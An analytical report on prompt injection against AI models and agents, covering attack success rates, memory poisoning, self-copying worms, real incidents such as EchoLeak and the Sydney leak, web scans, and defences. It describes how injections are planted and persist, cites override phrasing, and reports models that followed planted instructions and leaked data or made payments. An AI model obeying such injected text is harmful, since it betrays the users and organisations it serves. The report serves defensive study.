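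Differences in protections can also complicate comparisons between companies. In the Gray Swan benchmark, the Claude models ran without protections designed for prompt injection, while other companies' models ran through their public services, which may include such protections. This should, if anything, favor the other models, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead. Attacks from a competition also tend to work better on the models that participants were attacking, so Anthropic left those models out of its September comparison.

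Other developers' figures can be hard to compare. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injections and 97.13% robust to indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections applied independently to each attempt, an attacker would have a 35% chance of success after 15 attempts. But the earlier GPT 5.6 Sol began at a similar 3.1% on a different test and reached only 20.0%, so GPT-6 Sol's score could be consistent with very different levels of risk from repeated attempts.

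Low attack success rates may also mean that a test has become too easy for the models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI responded by training an automated attacker. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses attacks on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells security services and benefits from finding weaknesses, but one verified success would show that the model was not immune, even if no attacks succeeded in other tests.

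### The risk of getting caught

Shade can make 200 attempts because nobody stops it. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and each attempt makes detection more likely.

A simple extension of the formula gives an idea of how much detection matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker caught and blocked with probability *d*, and otherwise has no effect. The attacker keeps going until one of the first two things happens. The chance that success comes first is

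*p* / (*p* + *d*)

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (*p*) and there is no detection, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If 2% of attempts lead to a block (*d*), the chance of ever succeeding falls to 20%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Halving *p* or doubling *d* would lower it to 11%.

Nobody has published a value of *d* for these products, and it surely varies. An attacker who sends 200 strange emails to the same person is likely to attract attention, but sending one to each of 200 people allows just as many attempts while each recipient sees only one. The company that runs all 200 assistants is better placed to notice the pattern, if it compares what the assistants read.

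## How an injection can persist and spread as a system is used

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that information can influence a later session only if it leaves something behind that outlasts the session it came from. The model's weights normally stay the same between sessions, so repeated use does not in itself make the model more likely to follow injected instructions. If each session also starts with an empty context window, an injection that worked in one session has no effect on the next, and the attacker's next attempt has the same chance of success as the first.

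Applications can leave an injection, or its effects, in at least four places:

| Route | What the system keeps | When a model reads it again | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The injected text and the model's replies | On each later turn | A new conversation, or the text dropping out of the context window |
| Long-term memory | A note or preference, often reworded | In every session, or when a search finds it | Deletion of the entry and any copies |
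| A shared document store | The attacker's document | When any user's question brings it up | Removal of the document |
| Another agent's input | A copy in an email, file or message | When the next agent opens it | An agent that reads the copy without passing it on |

An injection usually lasts the shortest time in the conversation, although bad advice often continued into later turns in Lee and colleagues' medical experiment. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on assistants built on Google's Gemini, and they class this short-term poisoning separately from permanent poisoning of memory.

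### A false memory in Gemini

In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could plant false facts about a user in Gemini's long-term memory. His post on the blog Embrace The Red, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, describes a user who uploads a document about Einstein, asks for a summary and then replies to a question at the end of the summary. After that reply, Gemini saved a note that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. When Rehberger later asked Gemini how old he was, it answered 102.

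Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, including its memory, while processing untrusted content. The attack worked because this protection did not cover the user's next reply, which Gemini treated as a request to save the note.

Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low, because the user had to interact with Gemini and because Gemini shows a notice when it updates its memory. Rehberger answered that the impact on an individual user could still be significant. Requiring interaction seems a weak barrier, since an ordinary chat reply was enough. The notice is more useful, but only if the user reads it and recognises the entry as false. Most people would notice a wrong age, but they might mistake a note that they prefer a certain brand for something they once said. The demonstration does not show how often the attack would work.

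### Companies that try to plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found businesses using the same idea for marketing. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, intended to influence an assistant's memory. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. They offered readers a button for an AI summary, which also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

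Because the request arrives as the user's own message, even a model that ranked text perfectly by role would give the company's instruction the user's authority.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in its own Copilot assistant. Its examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, a small firm invests its reserves in cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice.

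Most assistants let users view and delete their stored memories. Microsoft recommends doing this regularly and asking the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation. Asking for an explanation is less reliable, because attacked models can give plausible reasons for false conclusions, as they did in the medical experiments.

### From a stored entry to a changed answer

A stored injection affects a later session only if it gets through three stages:

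P(effect) = P(stored) × P(read again, if stored) × P(acted on, if read)

Xie and colleagues measured each stage in 486 cases, with five models working as agents in shopping, travel and finance. They gave an agent the attacker's content, ended the session, discarded the conversation and started a new session with a harmless request. On average, 41.9% of the injections affected the new session.

The attack failed at different stages in different models. In the shopping tasks, GLM-5.1 stored only 37.0% of the injections but acted on every one it read again, for an overall attack success rate of 34.6%. Llama 3.1 8B stored 96.3% but acted on only 39.6% of those it read again, for an overall rate of 28.4%.

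The type of store also affected whether an entry reached the model again. Entries always did when the store loaded in full at the start of every session. When the agent had to search the store, they came back only about half the time, mostly because the agent never ran the search.

False facts affected the later session in 73.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for changes to the agent's actions and 6.8% for changes to its preferences. The high rate for facts may not depend on the model following an instruction, because Kawada and Kellis found that models also use false statements that come without a command.

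*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates for preferences and similar goals than Xie and colleagues found. It tested six models with 700 pairs, each combining an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory about the user. When a later question related to the false memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests aimed at how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Xie and colleagues' preference attacks had to override the agent's existing criteria for making a choice, while a false preference in an open conversation may have nothing to compete with.

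When the later question was unrelated, the success rate fell to 1.0% or less. Attacks on an agent's actions succeeded 3.0% to 66.0% of the time on related tasks and at most 5.0% of the time on unrelated ones. A false memory about a favourite drink may therefore influence most conversations about drinks but almost none about tax.

These rates come from an attack that the researchers optimised. It got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to store at least 91.5% of the false memories when the models controlled their own memory, compared with at most 4.2% for a simpler published attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of the false memories aimed at conversation but only 6.5% of those aimed at actions. The researchers also took some attacks that had already worked and tried them on the public chat interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22.

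A stored rule can change a decision without disturbing the rest of the task. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a complete expense summary but names the wrong company to be reimbursed because of a note it read in an earlier session. The researchers tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models. After storing a rule from outside content, the agents followed it in 59.4% to 76.4% of later sessions. In 55.7% of cases on average, they also finished the task with no visible irregularity in how they worked.

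Those rates exclude cases in which the agent never stored the rule. The first session also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made storage more likely. In a smaller test with Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent chose the attacker's preferred product in 40.0% of later sessions after seeing an image with an injection and in 2.5% after seeing a clean image.

Filters may not recognise such entries, which can look like ordinary notes. Xie and colleagues tested four open-source filters, and the best flagged 14.8% of the injections when they arrived and 36.2% when they came back in a later session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving information more readily improves agents' performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, so making memory less active would reduce both.

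### One injection over many sessions

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed single injections for longer. They gave agents series of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session, and placed an injection in one tool result during the first. They then checked every later session for the behaviour the attacker wanted. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and a simple injection:

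| Memory system | Series in which the system stored the injection | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions that followed it | Series with at least one such session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

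The injection succeeded 21% to 25% of the time in the session where it arrived, more often than in an average later session with the same memory system. A stored injection can still do more harm in total because there may be many later sessions.

Consider an invented assistant with rates close to those for Mem0. An injection has a 20% chance of affecting the session in which it arrives. If the assistant stores nothing, the expected number of affected sessions is 0.2. Now suppose that the assistant has a memory, and that the injection has an 8% chance of influencing each of the next 50 sessions, after allowing for the chance that the assistant never stored it. The expected number of later effects is

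50 × 0.08 = 4

or 20 times the expected effect on the first session. If the sessions were independent, the chance of at least one later effect would be 1 − 0.92^50, or 98.5%.

The sessions are unlikely to be independent, because they share the same memory. In the Letta results, the agent followed the injection in 15.3% of later sessions. If sessions were independent, even the shortest series, with two later sessions, would have had a 28% chance of at least one affected session. The chance would have been higher for the average series, which had more than seven later sessions. Only 16.7% of series had any affected sessions, but those series had about seven each, so the injection either kept working across sessions or had no effect.

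The invented assistant could behave in the same way. If the injection took hold for one user in five and then influenced 40% of that user's sessions, the average over all users would still be four affected sessions in 50, but each affected user would have about 20 and the others would have none. The rate also depends on the topic. If the injection influenced 60% of sessions related to the stored entry and 1% of unrelated ones, a user with six related sessions and 44 unrelated ones would also average about four affected sessions.

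### Whether the effects compound

In this example, each session adds the same expected amount of harm, whether or not an earlier session had an effect. The harm would compound only if there were some kind of feedback, such as an effect in one session making an effect in the next more likely.

Memory systems can help an injection persist by copying it. When an agent acts on a stored injection, the system may save a record of that session that includes the instruction. Of the sessions that retrieved the simple injection, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one such later copy, depending on the memory system. After Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues optimised the injection for each system, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting the original entry might therefore not end the effect. They suggest that several copies may also make an instruction look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but the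 optimised injections were also more persuasive in other ways, so comparing them with the simple one does not isolate the effect of copying.

Other results suggest that an injection's effect fades. In longer series that mixed different kinds of task, four of the five memory systems obeyed the injection in a smaller share of sessions after 30 sessions than in the first ten. Letta stayed at about 15%, probably because it supplies part of its memory in every session. Wang and colleagues also found a decline in a test with Claude Code. Among agents that had stored a rule, the share that followed it after four unrelated sessions fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

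A memory that already holds ordinary information seems to weaken an injection further. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the tasks began, the model followed the injection in only 0% (with Letta) to 5.3% of later sessions. An entry influences the model for longer if it is in a store the model always reads, but other information may stop it from getting into that store.

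This makes earlier results from emptier or simpler settings hard to apply to an assistant that someone has used for a year. MINJA, an attack that poisons an agent's memory using only queries, reportedly stored more than 95% of its injections and succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that the tests largely used idealised or controlled settings.

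### Document stores with many users

A poisoned memory usually affects one person, but Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned document can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Suppose 1,000 employees use an assistant that searches company files, and 3% of them ask a question in a given month that brings up the attacker's document. If the injection works 10% of the time, the company should expect three manipulated answers a month, with no further work by the attacker, until someone removes the document.

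An injected document has no effect until a search returns it, so it has to compete with the other documents in the store. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies this problem with agents that search a collection of emails. In one example, a user asks how many discrepancies occur in deals each day, and the search returns an email with instructions about how to answer. The agent reports the instructions instead of following them, but it cannot give any figures because the email contains nothing else of use. Even an injection that the model doesn't follow can displace a document that would have answered the question.

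### Prompts that copy themselves

An injection can compound in the strict sense when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. If an injection makes an agent copy it into an email, and the recipient's assistant does the same, the injection spreads like a computer worm.

In 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, an attack that spread an injection through email assistants that stored incoming messages and searched them when writing replies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became public. Poisoned messages caused the assistants to copy the injection into new emails and add sensitive information from the victim's mail. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. In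 a test of 20 successive hops, the injection kept copying itself and causing harm nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate fell to 64%, equivalent to losing about 2% at each hop.

Whether such an injection spreads or dies out depends on how many new assistants each compromised one compromises in turn. Suppose each message has a one-in-five chance of compromising its recipient's assistant. If each compromised assistant writes to ten new ones, it compromises two on average. The number of new cases then doubles every round, reaching about 1,000 in the tenth. If it writes to only three, it compromises 0.6 on average, and an outbreak that starts with one assistant stops after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cases, including the first. A modest reduction in the success rate, or in the number of messages that agents can send without approval, could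 therefore make a large difference. Real growth would slow as fewer uncompromised assistants remained.

Morris II was a controlled experiment with simple assistants, and later researchers have tested systems closer to real products. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study called Prompt Infection showed that instructions can pass directly between models that work together. The same paper presents a worm that spreads between different production agent frameworks through saved files, without anyone clicking or approving anything. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports self-copying attacks on OpenClaw that persist and continue over several hops. Researchers built the attacks in both papers, so they are evidence that widely used software is vulnerable, but not that criminals have released such a worm.

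OpenAI disclosed a similar finding on 25 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulated environments copied injections into their own emails and files. The injections came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, after the company added self-copying to the attacker's goals. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade press report, gives more detail. In the simplest case, an assistant answered an email from a personal trainer's office in the wrong language and included the injection in its reply. The target in the email and file tests was based on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, but a more complicated attack through Slack worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had no sign of such attacks outside its training environments.

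### Return through training

Injected output could also return if a developer trained a later model on conversations or web pages that contained it. The new model might then repeat a planted falsehood with no injection in its input, and deleting a memory or document would not correct the model. The memory experiments did not retrain any models, so they cannot show whether this happens.

According to CBINEWS, OpenAI deliberately uses self-copying injections in training. GPT-Red, which attacks models during training, now has self-copying as one of its goals, and OpenAI expects future models to resist these injections better as a result. Accidentally training a model on the results of a successful injection could make it less resistant, because it would learn from the corrupted output as if it were correct.

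## Incidents and measurements from deployed systems

Prompt injection again ranks first in OWASP's latest list of risks to language-model applications, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). Researchers have shown many times that attacks work on products in everyday use, but few documented cases involve an attacker taking something from an unwilling victim.

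### Bing Chat and ChatGPT search

In February 2023 a Stanford student told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its earlier directions, and the chatbot printed its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. This was a direct injection that used only the chat window available to every user. A second student confirmed the result by posing as an OpenAI developer. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said its controls were continually evolving. The leak exposed text Microsoft had meant to keep private, but there is no sign that any user lost data or money.

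The Guardian tested an indirect injection on ChatGPT's search tool in December 2024. The attacker needs only a web page for this. Text hidden from human visitors made ChatGPT assess a product positively even when the page contained negative reviews. Someone who asked ChatGPT about the product instead of reading the page would have had no reason to doubt the answer. The test shows that sellers could have misled shoppers this way, but not that any had done so.

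### Papers and résumés with hidden instructions

In 2025 people started hiding instructions to AI systems in documents for their own benefit. Nikkei Asia reported on academic papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be favourable, and in October the New York Times described job applicants using the same tactic on software that screens résumés. One method is white text on a white page. Two years earlier, Liu, Jia and colleagues had used almost the same example, an altered résumé, to define prompt injection.

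These attackers control only their own submission, and they get very little feedback because a rejection can have many causes. No single vendor could patch the problem, since the instructions were in ordinary documents and could reach whichever model a reviewer or recruiter used.

It is unclear whether the hidden text changed any decisions. It has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper without a model, and a paper that received a good review may have deserved it. Testing this would require running the same reviewing system on the same paper with and without the hidden text, as researchers did with hospital notes. Any harm would fall mainly on other authors and applicants, who would be unlikely to find out.

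### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search returned that email, the instructions entered the context window along with confidential material and could cause Copilot to send some of that material out of the company. Security specialists call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to click on anything.

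Microsoft had patched the flaw in May, before the disclosure, and said it knew of no compromised customer systems. Reddy and Gujral later called EchoLeak the first zero-click injection to work against a language-model product in real use. There is no public evidence that anyone except the researchers used the exploit. That is only moderately reassuring, because an employee would have had little to notice, and evidence of an attack would probably have to come from Microsoft's own records.

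In August 2024 Johann Rehberger, who later planted a false memory in Gemini, demonstrated an email that caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak login codes. In January 2026 the security company Varonis described a link that let an attacker keep extracting data from a Copilot session after the user clicked it once.

### Two cases in which money moved

Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet in a public game, where people paid for the chance to talk it into giving them the money. In November 2024 someone persuaded it to hand over about $47,000, partly by posing as an administrator. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of such an attack, although the money was a prize. Winning it took 482 attempts, which shows that attackers can succeed despite a low success rate per attempt if nobody stops them from trying again.

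The other case may not have been prompt injection. In March 2025 a trading bot called AIXBT sent 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000, to an outsider. One cryptocurrency news site reported that someone had scammed the bot, but another, The Block, reported that a hacker had gained unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard. If the attacker controlled the bot through its dashboard, even a model that ignored every injection in its ordinary input might not have prevented the transfer.

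### Websites that ask agents to pay

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a scam from July 2026 in which a website posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. Its creator had filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly in searches for help with that software. Text hidden from human visitors told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to clear an error. The money would go to the attacker, and the buyer would get a fake key. Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories, each pointing to a similar site.

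It is unclear whether any agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the $3 requested on the site. The site also accepted cards, and card payments would not appear in the wallet's records. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so even a matching payment might have come from a person. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. That seems plausible, but the attacker would need many victims to make much money.

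Zscaler then built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, and had it visit the site in a sandbox where no real money was at risk. Four of the 26 models it tested made payments: two of Meta's Llama 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The company calls its results evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The website was real, but all the measured payments took place in the sandbox. Zscaler did not publish how many times it ran each model. If it ran each one once, a model that pays 10% of the time would have had a 90% chance of not paying in the test.

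A second site in the report imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to ignore their previous directions and treat the imitation as the official site. When the researchers asked which sites were trustworthy, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. None of the 26 models accepted it when they could also see the real site.

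The models may have obeyed the hidden command, or they may have believed the page, which falsely named the real DeBank site as its publisher. Having the real site as a reference helped, which is a reason to suspect false belief, since a reference can correct a mistaken fact but has no obvious way to cancel a command. Kawada and Kellis's experiments make this distinction important, but readers can rarely draw it from incident reports.

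### The promptware review

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has become one step in a longer attack that resembles malicious software, which they call promptware. They divide such an attack into seven possible stages:

| Stage | What the attacker achieves |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The injection reaches the model |
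| Privilege escalation | The model disregards its safeguards or instructions |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what data and tools it can reach |
| Persistence | The injection survives into later sessions |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other applications, devices or people |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the final result, such as stolen data |

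In the review, EchoLeak has four of these stages: the email arrives, its instructions get past Copilot's protections, it stays in the mailbox until a search retrieves it, and the data leaves. No attack in the review has more than five stages.

The abstract gives the number of attacks with four or more stages as at least 21, but the full list contains 22, and 15 of those date from 2025 or January 2026. Counting the stages in each entry gives the following results:

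| Period | Attacks | Average number of stages | Four or more stages | With persistence | With lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3.8 | 7 (58%) | 5 (42%) | 3 (25%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 4.0 | 15 (71%) | 12 (57%) | 8 (38%) |

The average number of stages per attack rose, mostly between 2023 and 2024, but the 2023 average is based on three attacks. The later change is small. If two of the 2024 attacks with three stages had included a fourth, the share with four or more stages would have been 75%, higher than in the following period.

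Developers also gave their products memory, email access and the ability to run code, which made more stages of an attack possible, even for an attacker no more skilled than before. Seven of the 21 attacks in the latest period targeted coding assistants, which often have access to passwords and can run commands.

Most entries are demonstrations by researchers, so the review is a better record of what is possible than of what criminals do. Rehberger alone is responsible for 12 of the 36, so the list depends heavily on what one researcher chose to study. The list also includes ArtPrompt, a method of disguising forbidden requests as pictures made of text characters, which is a jailbreak under the definitions used here.

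The review is more persuasive about how to assess risk. An assistant that follows an injection is much more dangerous if it has memory, private data and a way to send data out than if it has none of these. A success rate for the first stage doesn't measure this difference.

### Scans of the public web

People find incidents by noticing them or by looking for flaws, so a scan of the web can provide a more systematic sample. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly snapshot.

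Software first searched for phrases common in known injections. Google's model Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged with the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the phrase matches came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, published a report on web injections that illustrates the difficulty. It opens with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands in it, so it contains a real instruction to AI systems as well as examples of malicious ones.

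Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as hidden text asking assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in summaries of their pages, and others told AI systems to stay away. One tried to send AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, as the Guardian's test had suggested they might. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and that most came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

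The number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also did not say whether the figure adjusts for changes in the size of the archive. A snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, so a difference in size could in principle explain the whole increase.

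Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's scan and research from the security company Forcepoint, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. Without a count of injected pages, we can't tell how common these traps are.

The scan must also have missed some injections. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login and most social media. The search for familiar phrases would miss an injection written as a plausible business request, and OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly take that form. Google's finding that attackers were unsophisticated may therefore partly reflect how it searched.

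### Different readings of similar pages

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, uses detections from Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring and reaches the more alarming conclusion that attackers are now actively using indirect injection. The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Another 14.2% were attempts to destroy data, and 9.5% were attempts to get past AI content moderation.

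These are shares of the injections Unit 42 found. It did not publish how many injections it found or how many pages it examined, so the figures can't show how common attacks are on the web or how likely an agent is to encounter an attempt to destroy data.

The reports also differ in how they interpret threats. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wants, because defenders can seldom see which attacks succeed. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if the site's owner wrote it as a joke and no agent with a database ever visits. Google would probably classify many such comments as experiments or pranks. Unit 42's ratings are a reasonable way to decide which injections to study first, but they don't estimate risk.

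Unit 42's most interesting case was a page selling military-style glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad-review system to approve the product. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known malicious injection aimed at ad review. Repeating the request in so many forms suggests more effort than a prank would take, and the seller had an obvious financial motive. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad-review system.

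The same fake running blog appears in Unit 42's report and in Zscaler's report four months later. The two companies therefore seem to have found parts of the same operation, so adding their cases together would count it twice. The overlap also suggests that the operation continued for several months after Unit 42's report.

### Check Point's fivefold rise

*The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, by the security company Check Point, reports that indirect injections rose fivefold in three months. Check Point bases this figure on detections of longer malicious payloads (attack text) between March and May 2026. Check Point Research also treats the growth in long payloads as a sign that indirect injection is increasing.

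A payload's length is only an indirect sign of where it came from. Long instructions are easier to hide in a document than in a short message, but users can also paste long jailbreaks into a chat window. The fivefold figure is a ratio between two periods, so it doesn't show whether detections were rare or common at the start.

Detections can also rise for reasons unrelated to attackers:

detections = items checked × share with an injection × share of those injections recognised

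If a security company doubles the content it checks and improves its detector so that it recognises 50% of injections instead of 20%, its detections will rise fivefold even when the share of content containing an injection stays the same. There is no evidence that this explains Check Point's figure, but the ratio alone can't rule it out. Google scanned successive versions of one archive, which avoids some of these problems, and found much slower growth. However, it looked at web pages in an earlier period, so both results could be right.

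| Source | What it counted | Denominator | Attempts known to have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A 32% rise in malicious injections | Archive snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, without the number of injected pages | None reported |
| Unit 42 | Shares of detected injections by aim and method | Not published | None confirmed against ad-review systems |
| Check Point | A fivefold rise in detections of longer payloads | None in the ratio | Not measured by the ratio |
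| Zscaler, websites | Two campaigns | No defined sample | None confirmed |
| Zscaler, sandbox | Models that paid or misjudged a site | 26 models | Four paid, two misjudged the site |

### What incident reports leave out

Published incidents make attacks seem to succeed much more often than they do, because researchers and journalists have little reason to write about an injection that failed. If someone tries 500 products and breaks five, the public may hear only about the five.

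The number of successful attacks may be higher than the number publicly reported. A biased recommendation or a missing line in a summary looks normal to the user, and a company that discovers a theft may keep it private. "No known harm" is stronger evidence when a vendor has searched detailed records than when nobody could have noticed the harm.

Zscaler, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against prompt injection, so they have a commercial interest in the problem appearing serious. Zscaler and Unit 42 both use their reports to promote that protection. This is a reason to be careful with words like "weaponized" and with growth figures that lack a starting number, but not to dismiss the websites they found, since other researchers can examine those. Google has mixed incentives. It sells AI agents and benefits if people think they are safe, but it also advertises its security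 work and predicts that attacks will grow.

### Why field and laboratory rates differ

The expected number of harmful events among deployed agents depends on four quantities:

harmful events = pages read × share with an injection × share of injections obeyed × share of those that cause harm

Laboratory tests mostly estimate the third quantity. Participants in the public competition succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but every attempt involved an injection, so this rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. A web scan provides evidence about the second quantity, but not about whether any agent obeyed an injection. A laboratory rate of 5% and a field rate of one injection per million pages could both be correct for the same agent.

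Multiplying the two rates would still give an unreliable estimate, because agents do not choose pages at random. Suppose that one page in a million contains a malicious injection, agents read 100 million pages a day, and they obey 0.5% of the injections they encounter. If they read pages at random, they would encounter 100 injections a day and obey one every two days. Now suppose an attacker gets a single page to the top of the results for a common programming error, and 2,000 agents visit it each day. A scan would count it as one page, the same as an injected page that no agent visits, but at the same 0.5% rate it would produce ten successes a day.

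The share of injections that agents follow may also differ in deployed systems. It should be lower for a typical web page, because its author, unlike the competition's participants, can't see how the agent responds. But some companies run older models with few protections, and an attacker who reaches enough agents will find some of them. Reflection's fixed message is perhaps the closest laboratory equivalent, and its success rate varied widely between models.

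Permissions determine much of the fourth quantity. Zscaler's test agent could pay anyone any amount, so an agent that obeyed the website lost money every time. An assistant without a payment tool could not pay, even if it treated everything on the same page as true. The user might still lose money if the assistant passed on the advice to buy a licence.

Companies that run agents are in the best position to measure these quantities together. They can count the outside documents their agents read, test a random sample for injections, and check what the agents did next. A random sample would avoid the bias towards striking cases, but it would have to be very large if only one document in a million contained an attack. Searching with a filter would take less effort, but it would miss the injections the filter didn't recognise, and those might be the most likely to succeed.

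## Tests of defences and the dispute over whether the flaw can be fixed

Finding injections in an agent's input helps only if something then stops the agent from acting on them. Developers can intervene at four points between a stranger's text and a harmful action:

| Kind of defence | Where it acts | Effect on a hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Inside the model | The model is less likely to obey the email |
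| Input screening | Before the model acts on outside text | A filter flags or removes the email |
| Action checks | After the model proposes an action | A check blocks the payment the email asked for |
| Application design | In the software around the model | The model that chooses actions never reads the email |

### Training, screening and checking

Developers already train models to rank text by its role, and some now also train them against automated attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The attacker, also a language model, drafted an injection, received a record of how a simulated agent responded, and could revise the draft several times before submitting it. The record included reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. One injection, in an email, made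 the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks found this way and released that version to all Atlas users.

Training of this kind works well against the attacker that supplied the examples. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red after training on its injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but an average of 3.77% of attacks succeeded in OpenAI's indirect tests. Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

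Input screening uses a filter or a second model to inspect outside text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a list of forbidden phrases is a weak filter because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters that have learned surface cues also reject harmless text.

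The probes that Anthropic uses to screen tool results made Claude Opus 5 harder to attack in the July coding test, but their benefit varies between models. With the probes, the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11, probably by chance.

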